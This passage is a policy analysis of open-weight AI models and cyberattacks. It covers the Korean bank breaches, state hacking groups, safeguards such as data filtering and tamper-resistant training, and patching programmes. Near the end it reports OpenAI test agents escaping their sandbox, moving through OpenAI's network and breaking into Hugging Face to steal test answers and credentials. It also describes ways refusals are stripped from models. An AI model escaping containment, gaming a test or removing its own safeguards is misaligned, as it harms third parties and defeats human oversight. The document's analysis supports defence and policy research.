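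The most important missing fact for a decision about open weights is where the DeepSeek model ran. DeepSeek publishes weights and also sells access to models on its own servers. If the attacker ran a private copy, publishing the weights helped the attack. If the attacker paid for DeepSeek's service, the company could have seen the requests, and the attack would have been possible even if it had never published any weights. The breaches would then be evidence that a provider failed to stop a customer. The House Committee on Homeland Security, in a November 2026 report on Chinese open-weight models, nevertheless presents South Korea as "an early warning". That is a reasonable warning about cheap, capable models, but the public evidence doesn't show that open weights enabled the breaches.

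It also does not show that AI did. Park reports that the regulator found security deficiencies at 130 of 555 financial firms, including missing updates, unsupported systems and a lack of round-the-clock monitoring. A competent thief with ordinary tools might have got into some of these firms.

### Criminals and opportunists

Two explanations of the Korean breaches imply different marginal risks. President Lee Jae Myung said that people could now use AI to hack "with ease even without specialized skills", according to Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers told reporters that AI let one person attack many targets very quickly. President Lee describes a higher p for people who used to fail, while Meyers describes a higher N for someone who may already have been able to succeed. If the attacker was a trained security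 researcher, the case supports Meyers's explanation but is little evidence about novices. The police had not settled whether they were looking for an individual or an organised group, according to Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*.

Organised criminals can already use closed services until the provider bans them, then open new accounts. They can also buy stolen passwords and hire specialists. Stealing a frontier model's weights is probably beyond most gangs, but they can download published models. A new open-weight release gives them a stronger model that they can keep using without being banned. The House Committee on Homeland Security estimates that stripping GLM-5.3's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing, which a gang can recover from one successful theft. Since one exploit attempt with GLM-5.3 cost the Japanese institute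 less than $17, a gang can also afford to attack many firms that were not previously worth a specialist's time.

Low-skill opportunists have fewer alternatives to open models, because they can't steal weights and closed services refuse many of their requests. But they may not know how to install a model that needs several data-centre chips, so open release helps them mainly when somebody else does the difficult work. One skilled person can strip a model's safeguards and post the result, and a tool such as ARTEX can plan an attack for them. A new large model may help them little if they still can't run it, and a weaker one that fits on a home computer could help them more.

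Developers also can't reverse the spread of their tools. On 10 October, after the Korean breaches, ARTEX's developer stopped updating it and publishing its code, but existing copies still worked, as 한 (2026) reports in *한국 금융권 해킹에 악용된 '아르텍스'···개발자, 공개·업데이트 중단*. A week later, according to CrowdStrike, a different group was using ARTEX against governments.

### States

CrowdStrike links the group it calls Vapor Panda to China. Its report *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) says the group used ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. The campaign targeted more than 200 organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). One ARTEX controller attacked entities in at least 14 countries over 11 days from 17 October. CrowdStrike says the group broke into the foreign ministries of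 two Latin American countries and an interior ministry in the Middle East. Bot Mutiny notes that neither CrowdStrike's report nor the press coverage it drew on cites confirmation from a government or a victim.

If CrowdStrike is right, spies and a suspected data thief used the same tool and the same family of models within weeks of each other. The spies may have gained less from them, because a state has more alternatives.

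State-sponsored groups can use closed services. *AI-Driven Deepfake-Based Military ID Forgery APT Campaign*, by the South Korean security firm Genians, describes an attack the firm detected in July 2025, in which a state-sponsored group had used ChatGPT to make sample military identity cards. According to The Asia Business Daily, CrowdStrike found that Famous Chollima, a North Korean group, used ChatGPT and Gemini. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and got into a few. Anthropic banned the accounts, but only after the attacks had begun.

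A state can also try to steal the model itself. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. Distillation is another way to copy a model. The House Committee on Homeland Security writes that federal investigations found major Chinese developers harvesting the outputs of American models through proxy networks and fraudulent accounts. The committee is campaigning for American alternatives to Chinese models, so it is not a neutral source, but this kind of copying is much easier than breaking into a data centre.

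For a state with all these options, an open release probably adds more privacy than capability, because no foreign company can read the requests or close the account. Genians found "multiple indications" that Kimsuky, another North Korean group, had used and experimented with locally run models. North Korea has no AI developer comparable to DeepSeek or Moonshot, so it probably gains more from foreign open weights than China does.

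Which attackers an open release helps can change over time, as China's armed forces show. In 2024, researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army described a military tool they had built on an early version of Llama, an American model. Meta called that version outdated. Chinese military users have since turned to domestic models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen army procurement notices that year mentioned DeepSeek, and that the state arms maker Norinco had unveiled a vehicle that ran on it. Procurement notices are evidence only of what an army wants, and Reuters could not establish whether all the systems in the documents it examined had been built.

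DeepSeek could supply its models to the Chinese military without publishing them, so publication adds little to what that military can obtain. An American open-weight model would add more only if it were better than the Chinese models for some military purpose. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, is behind Kimi K3.1 Pro overall, so withholding Ergo would probably deny the Chinese military little. Withholding a future American model that overtook the Chinese ones would deny it more.

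### What incident records cannot show

Recorded cases misrepresent how attackers divide their work between open and closed models. The provider of a closed model can search its logs for misuse and publish what it finds, as Anthropic did. The developer of an open-weight model has no logs to search for private copies, and Kapoor and colleagues point out that, by default, the developer doesn't see requests even when a cloud company runs the model. A count of public cases may therefore show more misuse of closed models only because that misuse is easier to detect.

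The cases that investigators do find may not be typical. CrowdStrike obtained files and transcripts from Vapor Panda's controller because the controller intermittently exposed them. More careful groups would leave less to find. Even when an attack is detected, the attacker often isn't identified. Of 18 suspected overseas attacks on South Korean financial firms since 2024, the attackers remain unidentified in 16, according to The Korea Herald's *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026). An analyst can't work out from such a sample which class of attacker benefits most.

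Seeing a tool in use does not prove misuse. *금융권 해킹 연루 AI 도구, 수백 대 서버서 포착…해커 신원 추적(종합)* (김 and 최, 2026) reports that observers saw hundreds of servers around the world running ARTEX. Some may belong to criminals and others to companies testing their own networks, which was ARTEX's intended purpose.

Findings can also lose their caveats as they pass from one record to another. Genians reported indications that Kimsuky had used and experimented with local models. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *North Korean Hacking Group Uses AI Tools to Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) describes the group as deploying local AI tools to automate attacks. A researcher who counts entries in such a database will record a tentative finding as an established use.

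The hardest thing to learn from an incident is what the attacker would have done without the model. A successful attack on a bank with DeepSeek does not show whether the same person would otherwise have failed, used Claude, hired someone or picked an easier bank. Transcripts could help in some cases. If a closed model repeatedly refused a request and the attacker then completed the step with an open-weight one, that would be fairly direct evidence of marginal risk, though the attacker might still have found another way round the refusal. Experiments can get closer to an answer by giving comparable people the same task with and without a model, as researchers have done for biology, but volunteers may not behave like criminals.

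### One threat assessed for three classes

In one example, an attacker breaks into a financial firm through a known flaw in its internet-facing software and copies the customer records. The proposed release is an open-weight model that writes exploits as well as Mythos 5, and the open model GLM-5.3 is already public. Kapoor and colleagues' second and third steps leave open models out of the baseline, but an assessor in late 2026 has to include GLM-5.3 because it would still be available if the new release were blocked.

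| Step | State hacking unit | Organised criminals | Low-skill opportunists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Steals records to identify people worth spying on | Steals records to sell them or extort the firm | Attack whichever firms a ready-made tool can enter |
| Existing risk | High: own specialists, closed services and possibly stolen or distilled models | Substantial: hired skills, stolen passwords and GLM-5.3 | Low per attempt, but many people could try |
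| Existing defences | Updates and monitoring; arrest is unlikely | Updates, monitoring, account bans and police | Updates, refusals by closed services and the difficulty of running a large model |
| Added risk | Small: more privacy and faster work | Largest: better exploits against more firms | Uncertain: small until someone packages the model |
| Cost of defending | High: the firm must also detect intruders who get past its updates | Moderate: faster updates and round-the-clock monitoring | Low: install the updates that already exist |
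| Main uncertainty | Whether the state already has an equivalent model | Whether gangs run private copies or pay for a service | Whether novices can finish an attack when the tool gets stuck |

Nobody has measured the added risk for any of these classes, so the ratings are judgements. The case for rating organised criminals highest is that a better model lets them attack more firms with a better chance of success, and that they have the money and skill to use it soon after release. If a large trial showed that novices could complete such attacks with a packaged model, opportunists would be rated higher, because there are so many more of them.

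The ranking also applies only to this threat. For an attack meant to disable a power grid during a war, L would be far larger for a state, so even a small increase in the state's chance of success could outweigh everything the criminals gained.

The choice of baseline matters most for the opportunists. The new model may add little for those who could already download GLM-5.3. But they are in a much better position than in March 2026, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and most of that improvement would remain if the government blocked the new release. The cheapest response to this class of attacker is to install updates that software makers have already issued, which many of South Korea's financial firms had neglected to do.

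## Testing and safeguarding a model before its weights are released

Opportunists, criminal gangs and state units differ in how much effort they can put into altering a downloaded model. A safeguard in an open-weight model works only against people who can't or won't make the effort to remove it, so the developer has to find out before release how much effort removing each safeguard takes.

### Removing dangerous material from the training data

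A developer can start safeguarding a model before training begins, by filtering the training text. If that text contains nothing about making viruses more infectious, a later user can't recover that knowledge with a clever prompt and has to supply it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text.

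Their filter had two stages. A program searched each document for specialist biology terms, passed the more than 90% with few or none, and flagged the rest. A small classifier then checked the flagged documents and removed those it classified as dangerous. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, 8.4% of the main training set.

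The filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects. On questions about biology relevant to weapons, they scored close to chance when they judged each answer without seeing the alternatives. The researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, using 300 million tokens over 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with safeguards added after training.

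That attack took 17 hours on two data-centre chips, so the cost of computing would stop almost nobody. O'Brien and colleagues think getting the data might be a bigger obstacle. They retrained the models on an existing research dataset, which covers fairly harmless stand-ins for a real weapon and came from a project that cost over $200,000. A novice would struggle to assemble equivalent data for a real weapon, but a state programme with its own biologists probably could.

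Removing individual tokens from training data works better than removing whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, with medicine as a harmless test subject. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was as weak at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. With document filtering, the equivalent fraction was about one-thirtieth. The effect grew with model size, and performance in biology, a neighbouring field, fell only slightly. Teaching medicine back took 13 times as much text as it did for a model treated with "unlearning", a method meant to erase knowledge after training. The 7,000-fold figure is a reason to try the method at full scale, but it does not predict how well the method would keep weapons knowledge out of a model like GLM-5.3, which has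 almost 180 times as many weights as the largest model tested.

Removing only some of the biology data from a model's training set may not make the model any less capable in biology. OpenAI cut several biology datasets roughly in half when it trained gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not made these cuts. Gpt-oss was no worse at biology. The two models differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

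Filtering has other gaps. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models used it well. A person who can find the abstract could also read it, so the model's extra help may be small. But an AI agent that searches on its own could find far more than one abstract. Filtering also seems to work for facts but not for habits such as abusive language. Nobody knows how well it works for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge, so Moonshot's cut in Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking data is something of an experiment.

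Developers also need to filter text generated by other models. Mira Murati's company Thinking Machines used data generated by open models, including Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training its Inkling model, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). A developer that removes a subject from its own training data could reintroduce it by training on unfiltered data from other models.

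### Training refusals and making them harder to undo

Refusal training stops people who make a dangerous request and give up when the model refuses, but further training can reverse it. When Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss by rewarding it for complying, its refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly 0% while its general ability held up. Attackers often don't need to retrain the model, as Anthropic showed by getting past GLM-5.3's safeguards.

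Some developers therefore try to make refusals tamper-resistant. One approach simulates attacks during safety training and adjusts the weights until the refusals survive them. Another scrambles how the model internally processes harmful subjects. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with such defences, against nine kinds of tampering. They tried 40 settings of each attack on each model, and counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. They rated the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 (no help) to 1 (full and convincing help). Under the most effective attack, every model scored above 0.74.

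Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models. None withstood full-strength attacks, but one cut the harmfulness of a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07 under a short attack that used very little harmful data. Tamper resistance of this kind could therefore help against a half-hearted attempt, or when a careless firm's training data contains a few bad examples. A gang able to keep trying would get through. Most of these models had 8 billion weights or fewer, but early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results.

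### Testing the model as an attacker would alter it

A determined attacker will get past a model's refusals, so the developer needs to know what the model could then help that attacker do. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out by simulating such an attack with OpenAI's own training methods. They assumed the attacker had skilled staff, suitable data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

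For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web and answer specialist questions, including some about laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted mistakes. For hacking, they used 264 exercises from security competitions. They mainly compared the model with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level when it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

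The altered gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's biology tests and lower on the others. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in protocols. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, its average score was about the same as o3's and three to five points higher than that of DeepSeek's R1. The hacking training made little difference, and on simulated networks neither gpt-oss nor o3 succeeded without hints. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach the High threshold.

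Wallace and colleagues compared an altered gpt-oss with other open models as released, a cautious comparison that made gpt-oss's added risk look larger than it was. Their estimate of its absolute ability may still be too low, because they had few training examples, gave the model simple tools and did not restore the biology text that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI was also judging a product it wanted to release, and SecureBio's part in the work covered only biology.

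This kind of test helps a developer decide whether to publish a model's weights, but it doesn't stop attackers by itself, and its results go out of date. "No worse than existing models" set a different standard in August 2025 than it would after the release of GLM-5.3. Attackers can also connect old weights to better tools than the testers had.

### Opening access in stages

A staged release widens access to a model in steps, starting while the developer can still block any attacker who can't steal the weights. Z.ai let vetted security partners examine GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access through its own service, and published the weights last. Axios reports that Thinking Machines published Inkling's full weights in July 2026 but offered only a preview of Inkling-Small, a lighter model whose weights were to follow after testing. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*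 presents staged releases and support for defenders as ways to prepare the surrounding ecosystem. A stage is worth the delay only if the developer would change or cancel the release based on what it learned.

Some stages could last indefinitely. The Centre for Future Generations' *Can open weight models ever be safe* suggests that some future models' weights may go only to verified users. That would keep out most opportunists, but one dishonest or hacked user could publish the file. A developer can also split a model, running part on the user's machine and the rest on its own servers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that attackers can easily reconstruct a small hidden part and that splitting slows the model down. Running a large model in encrypted form is further off, because current methods can only handle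 models with tens of millions of weights.

### Tracking the copies

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can still look for altered copies in public places. It can check for an identifying mark that it built into the weights before release, or compare two sets of weights to see whether one descends from the other. If a hosting site finds a copy without its safeguards this way, it can delete it, but this stops only casual misusers.

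Current model watermarks can become undetectable after ordinary changes such as compression, fine-tuning or merging with another model. Comparing two models' weights can show whether they are related, but mapping every model on Hugging Face this way would take millions of comparisons, and new models are added every day. Developers can also learn indirectly about how released models might be misused by monitoring abuse of similar closed services and sharing incident reports.

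### What the November 2026 framework asks of developers

In the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.ai ask developers to judge a model by what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights, and to treat a capability as dangerous at a lower level than they would in a closed model. They call worst-case tests on altered versions "a necessary step" for an open release. They also say that outside auditors should have full access to the weights and the model's internal workings, and that developers should retest the affected parts if they later change the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or manner of release.

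The developer then places the model in one of three zones:

- **Green:** The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even if somebody strips or maliciously retrains the model. The developer may publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** The risk is tolerable only with further measures, such as staged release, access for vetted researchers, or a hosted service while the evaluation continues.
- **Red:** The model crosses a line that Concordia AI and its partners have defined for a field such as biology or hacking. The developer suspends the release.

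Hossain and colleagues could remove the refusals from every model they tried, so a developer can't get a model into the green zone by adding them. To qualify, the model has to lack the dangerous ability, or society has to be able to cope with it.

The framework's weak point is that developers make the decision themselves. Concordia AI and Z.ai recommend judging the model, its likely attackers, the conditions of its use and society's resilience together, with no separate test for each, so a developer under commercial pressure can justify moving a model from yellow to green. Z.ai is such a developer, and the framework uses Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 as its example of good staging.

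### The sixteen unsolved problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 technical problems that stand in the way of safer open-weight releases.

| Stage | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|
| Training data | Which dangers filtering can remove; how to filter across languages, media and larger datasets; whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless text |
| Training methods | Erasing knowledge so that retraining doesn't restore it; planting false beliefs about dangerous procedures without side effects; stopping a model from using dangerous material it looks up |
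| Tampering tests | A rigorous common standard; which alterations a worst-case test must include; how to pick the most informative attacks; how to test thousands of models |
| Staged access | How easily attackers can reconstruct withheld parts; how to make split models fast and cheap; whether hardware locks or encryption are practical |
| Tracking | Marks that survive ordinary changes; tracing models' ancestry on a large scale; affordable proof of how a developer trained a model |

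For a release decision, the most awkward item is choosing the worst-case alterations, because it raises the question of whether a model's resistance to them can ever be a serious barrier. Casper and colleagues note that thousands of steps of retraining may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. If data isn't an obstacle either, even the best filtered model gives limited protection.

### Whether removable safeguards are worth having

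Critics of removable safeguards argue that one skilled person can strip them from a model and post the result for others to use. Good evidence supports this. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards, according to Casper and colleagues, and altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

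Concordia AI and Z.ai concede that anyone with the weights can switch off a guard model, a second model that screens requests and replies. But they argue that it still prevents accidents, deters unsophisticated users and gives companies that build on the model a starting point. The strength of this argument probably depends on the model's size. A casual misuser needs somebody to host GLM-5.3, and a reputable host can serve the original version with the guard model on. If a model fits on a laptop, the misuser can download a version with the safeguards removed, so a refusal may delay them by only an afternoon.

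None of these experiments measured how many people give up when a model refuses. Whether refusals justify their drawbacks depends on that number and on the harm those people would have done. Refusals are a poor reason to publish a model that would be dangerous without them. Filtering training data is different because an attacker can't simply switch off its effects and has to find the missing material.

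### What safeguards cost and why developers underinvest

Filtering dangerous subjects out of training data does the most harm to people with good reasons to ask about them. A model that knows no virology is little use to a vaccine laboratory. O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with a method that scrambles harmful subjects, and the resulting models resisted answering biology questions even when the prompt contained the answer, which would hinder an honest researcher as much as an attacker. Crude filters can affect ordinary users too. When Rathi and Radford trained a document-filtered model to refuse medical questions, it refused everyday requests almost as often.

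Tamper resistance can reduce a model's performance even more. Hossain and colleagues found that one Llama model with such a defence scored about 18% on a general knowledge test, compared with 45% without it. The model lost some of those points by not following the required answer format, but it lost most of them by answering incorrectly.

Customers notice such losses at once, while the benefit goes to strangers who never learn that an attack failed. Özcan and colleagues observe that a rival can freely publish a model that a careful company considers too dangerous, so the company's caution may not prevent the harm. Casper and colleagues add that research on these safeguards is a risky investment with limited reward, since any safeguard will resist only so much tampering.

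Casper and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most downloaded model families of 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, one (gpt-oss) reported tests on altered versions of the model, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training, staged release or tracking. Developers may do more than they report, but this is harder to check because some major ones decline to promise outside testers legal protection.

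### Telling a real test from a formality

Someone reviewing a model for release should first ask which version the developer tested. On one set of questions about creating biological threats, gpt-oss as released scored zero because it refused to answer. After Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals and trained it further, it exceeded the experts' score of about 20%. A developer that tested only the released version could have reported the zero as evidence of safety.

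The reviewer then needs to know how hard the testers tried. Developers of tamper-resistant methods often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of retraining, but Casper and colleagues found that the best methods withstand several hundred when other researchers attack them. A single attack with default settings is therefore weak evidence of resistance, and a serious report lists the budget, the settings tried and the attempts that failed. It also shows that the altered model still works, because a developer could otherwise run an attack that badly damages the model and then announce that the result was too weak to be dangerous. One of Hossain and colleagues' attacks, run without a limit on damage, cut a Qwen model's score on general knowledge from 59% to 18%.

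Flawed test questions can make a model seem more knowledgeable than it is. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on a standard four-choice test of weapons-related biology, where random guessing should score 25%. They dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. A reviewer can ask whether the developer did the same, and whether the model had web search and other tools, since a filtered model may fail a question from memory but answer it correctly when given a relevant paper. Logs are also worth requesting. The Japanese institute used them to discover that its first, very low score for GLM-5.3 was caused by a fault in the set-up.

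A reviewer will probably learn the most by asking what test result would have stopped the release. If the developer wrote down a limit before testing, the reviewer can compare it with the score. If the developer chose the limit after seeing the score, or can't name one, the test did not affect the decision. The reviewer should also check that the developer tested the file it is about to publish. OpenAI ran its worst-case tests on a near-final version of gpt-oss and stated that the released version had similar abilities. A reviewer with access to both versions could confirm this by repeating a few of the tests.

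## Securing software and networks in the time available

Even if some developers test their models carefully, another may publish weights that help people break into networks. Defenders can still repair the software that attackers would target, ideally before the attackers get the model. Finding a flaw is only the first step, because the repair is not complete until every organisation running the software has installed the patch.

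### From discovery to installation

When someone finds a flaw in a program that hospitals use to store scans, an expert first has to reproduce the flaw and judge how serious it is. The program's maintainers then write, test and distribute a patch. Each hospital has to notice the patch, check that it breaks nothing and find a time to install it when the system is not busy. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the usual convention, under which the finder keeps the details private for 90 days or, if a patch comes sooner, until about 45 days after the patch.

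AI has sped up the discovery of software flaws far more than later steps such as checking and patching them. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May 2026 the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Security specialists had checked 1,752 of those 6,202, and confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as high or critical. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Many reports were recent, and a serious flaw took two weeks on average to patch, but several maintainers also said they lacked capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

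Installing fixes adds another delay. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) analyses more than a billion repair records from the security firm Qualys. The records cover flaws that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as already used by attackers. In 2025, 35% of the affected instances were still unrepaired 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27% in 2024. About 9% had no near-term prospect of repair.

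Verizon's annual study of data breaches used these records along with others. Across more than 13,000 organisations, it found that only 26% of the listed flaws were completely fixed in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to CyberScoop. The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 to 43 days. Abbasi gives a shorter median of nine days from detection to closure, probably because that figure counts each affected machine separately, while Verizon counts a flaw as fixed only when every affected machine is fixed.

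Abbasi's nine-day median did not change in 2025, so technicians were no slower than before, but they had more to do because the number of affected instances grew by 78% in a year, to 527 million. Verizon's data stop in October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so this backlog built up before Mythos Preview existed. Work has continued to arrive since then, and in October 2026 customers of the networking product Citrix NetScaler were still dealing with other recent flaws when they learned of a new critical one, according to Jones's *CISA calls on Citrix NetScaler customers to patch as new flaws disclosed* (2026).

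Some attacks come before a patch exists, and installing patches faster cannot protect anyone against them. The security firm Mandiant found in March that patches trailed exploits by an average of seven days, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026).

Attackers can also use a patch to locate the flaw it fixes. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 often turned such patches into at least partial exploits, so open-weight models make delays in installing patches more dangerous even if the models never find a new flaw.

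### What Project Glasswing has fixed

Project Glasswing is an example of defender-first access, in which selected defenders get a model before its wider release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partners, including Cisco, Cloudflare and at least one bank. Most of the partners build or maintain widely used software. In about a month, they found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. That was more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's May update gives no total for the flaws partners had fixed.

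The programme later added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Anthropic said it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the patches installed.

Counting flaws of every severity, the Cloud Security Alliance reports that by 22 May Anthropic had told maintainers of 281 open-source projects about 1,596 flaws, of which 97 had confirmed patches. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares Anthropic's public records as they stood nearly five months after the launch, when the company had 26,153 findings. Its detailed ledger listed 202 as fixed, but its dashboard showed 421. Even on the higher figure, fixes had risen by 324 since May, while findings had risen by 3,134.

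The backlog may be less dangerous than its size suggests. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity also doubts Anthropic's claim that about 91% of its checked findings are real, because the ledger contains more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. That comparison is weak evidence while most findings are still open. The 245 withdrawals make up 9% of the ledger, about the share expected if Anthropic's figure is right, though maintainers may reject more as they work through the reports.

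In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier objected that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since attackers could use them. But this doesn't explain why its own records differ on how many flaws maintainers have fixed.

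### Gold Eagle and the missing baseline

On 2 June 2026, President Trump ordered a national clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House (2026) launched in July as Gold Eagle. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Gold Eagle is meant to reduce duplicate scanning, check which reports are real and tell software makers and operators what to repair first. Reports arrive through VINCE, a system at Carnegie Mellon University that uses automation and AI to rank them for human analysts.

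The scheme could relieve some of the pressure on maintainers. Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure firm Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that checking reports and removing duplicates before they reached maintainers would be valuable. But she said that the Carnegie Mellon team had too few analysts, and that without more money, reports could wait for weeks or months.

Participation is voluntary, and companies have reasons to stay away. A cybersecurity lawyer warned that a bank reporting its flaws could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits (Pape, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, 2026). A central store of unpatched flaws would also be a valuable target. In November a cyber incident hit systems at FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau (Federal News Network, *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident*, 2026). The incident makes that concern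 harder to dismiss, though it doesn't show that anyone reached Gold Eagle.

Former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos would rather the government restaffed CISA, which Congress had already assigned to coordinate such warnings. IBM and Red Hat run a private alternative called Lightwell, the Linux Foundation runs another called Akrites, and the software security firm Chainguard runs a third called Athena. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, also describes state schemes. Anyone who finds a flaw now has to work out whom to tell first.

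The White House said at launch that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank flaws, but it did not say how many had been fixed, and the Treasury does not appear to have published a figure since. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline at once, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped".

Even a good count of repairs would not show how much harm either programme had prevented. A repair prevents an attack only if somebody would otherwise have found and used the flaw. Garrity identified 18 flaws that people had already patched before Anthropic reported them, so others find the same flaws independently, and some of them may be attackers. Better evidence would come from comparing break-ins at organisations that joined early with those at similar organisations that joined later. Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer at a partner bank. This is Anthropic's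 most concrete example of a loss avoided, and it did not involve patching.

### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could turn real software flaws into working attacks. According to OpenAI (2026), the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype, and the company had reduced their refusals and left off its usual misuse filters to measure their full ability. OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents on the test, according to ChinaTalk, and some of the tasks were impossible as set.

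The test environment had no direct internet access. The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in supporting software, moved through OpenAI's research network and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, where they expected to find answers to the test. They took solutions from its production database, along with several credentials. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* puts the total at about 17,600 recovered actions over roughly four and a half days.

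Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort through security alerts, detected the break-in by connecting several signals. The company closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It found no evidence that the intruder had altered the public models or datasets on its site.

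Hugging Face's staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the intruder had done, and they first tried commercial closed models. The log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. A later Hugging Face post, quoted in Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), names the models as Claude Opus and Fable and says the safeguards "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one".

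The staff switched to Nvidia's compressed version of GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own servers. AI agents using the model reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the intruder had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it or which model was involved. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that on 20 July OpenAI asked for help cancelling some Hugging Face credentials it had found during its own investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced this publicly the next day.

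### What the case shows about open models

Hugging Face needed a model that would read attack records immediately, and the one that worked was open-weight. Willison (2026) calls this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models hurts defenders. Safeguards that hinder an attacker can also hinder the victim, because both may submit the same code.

But the case doesn't show that defenders need open weights. A closed model without the block might have worked as well or better. Anthropic had announced a programme in May that lets verified security professionals use its models without some of the cyber safeguards, and OpenAI added Hugging Face to a similar programme after the break-in. A company that enrols before an attack may avoid the block, though it would still have to send its records to an outside provider and rely on that provider's service during a crisis.

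The case is also a poor guide to what most organisations could do. Hugging Face hosts open models and has unusual expertise and hardware. A small hospital might not have anyone who could set up GLM-5.2, let alone notice when the model's account of an attack was wrong. Hugging Face also has a commercial interest in openness, and the comparison of hours with days is the company's own estimate.

The case also offers little evidence about whether to publish the next model. GLM-5.2 was good enough despite trailing the best closed models, and it was already public, so blocking a later release would not have made it unavailable. Closed models with their refusals reduced carried out the break-in, so it is not evidence that open weights enable attacks either. Hugging Face added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial services.

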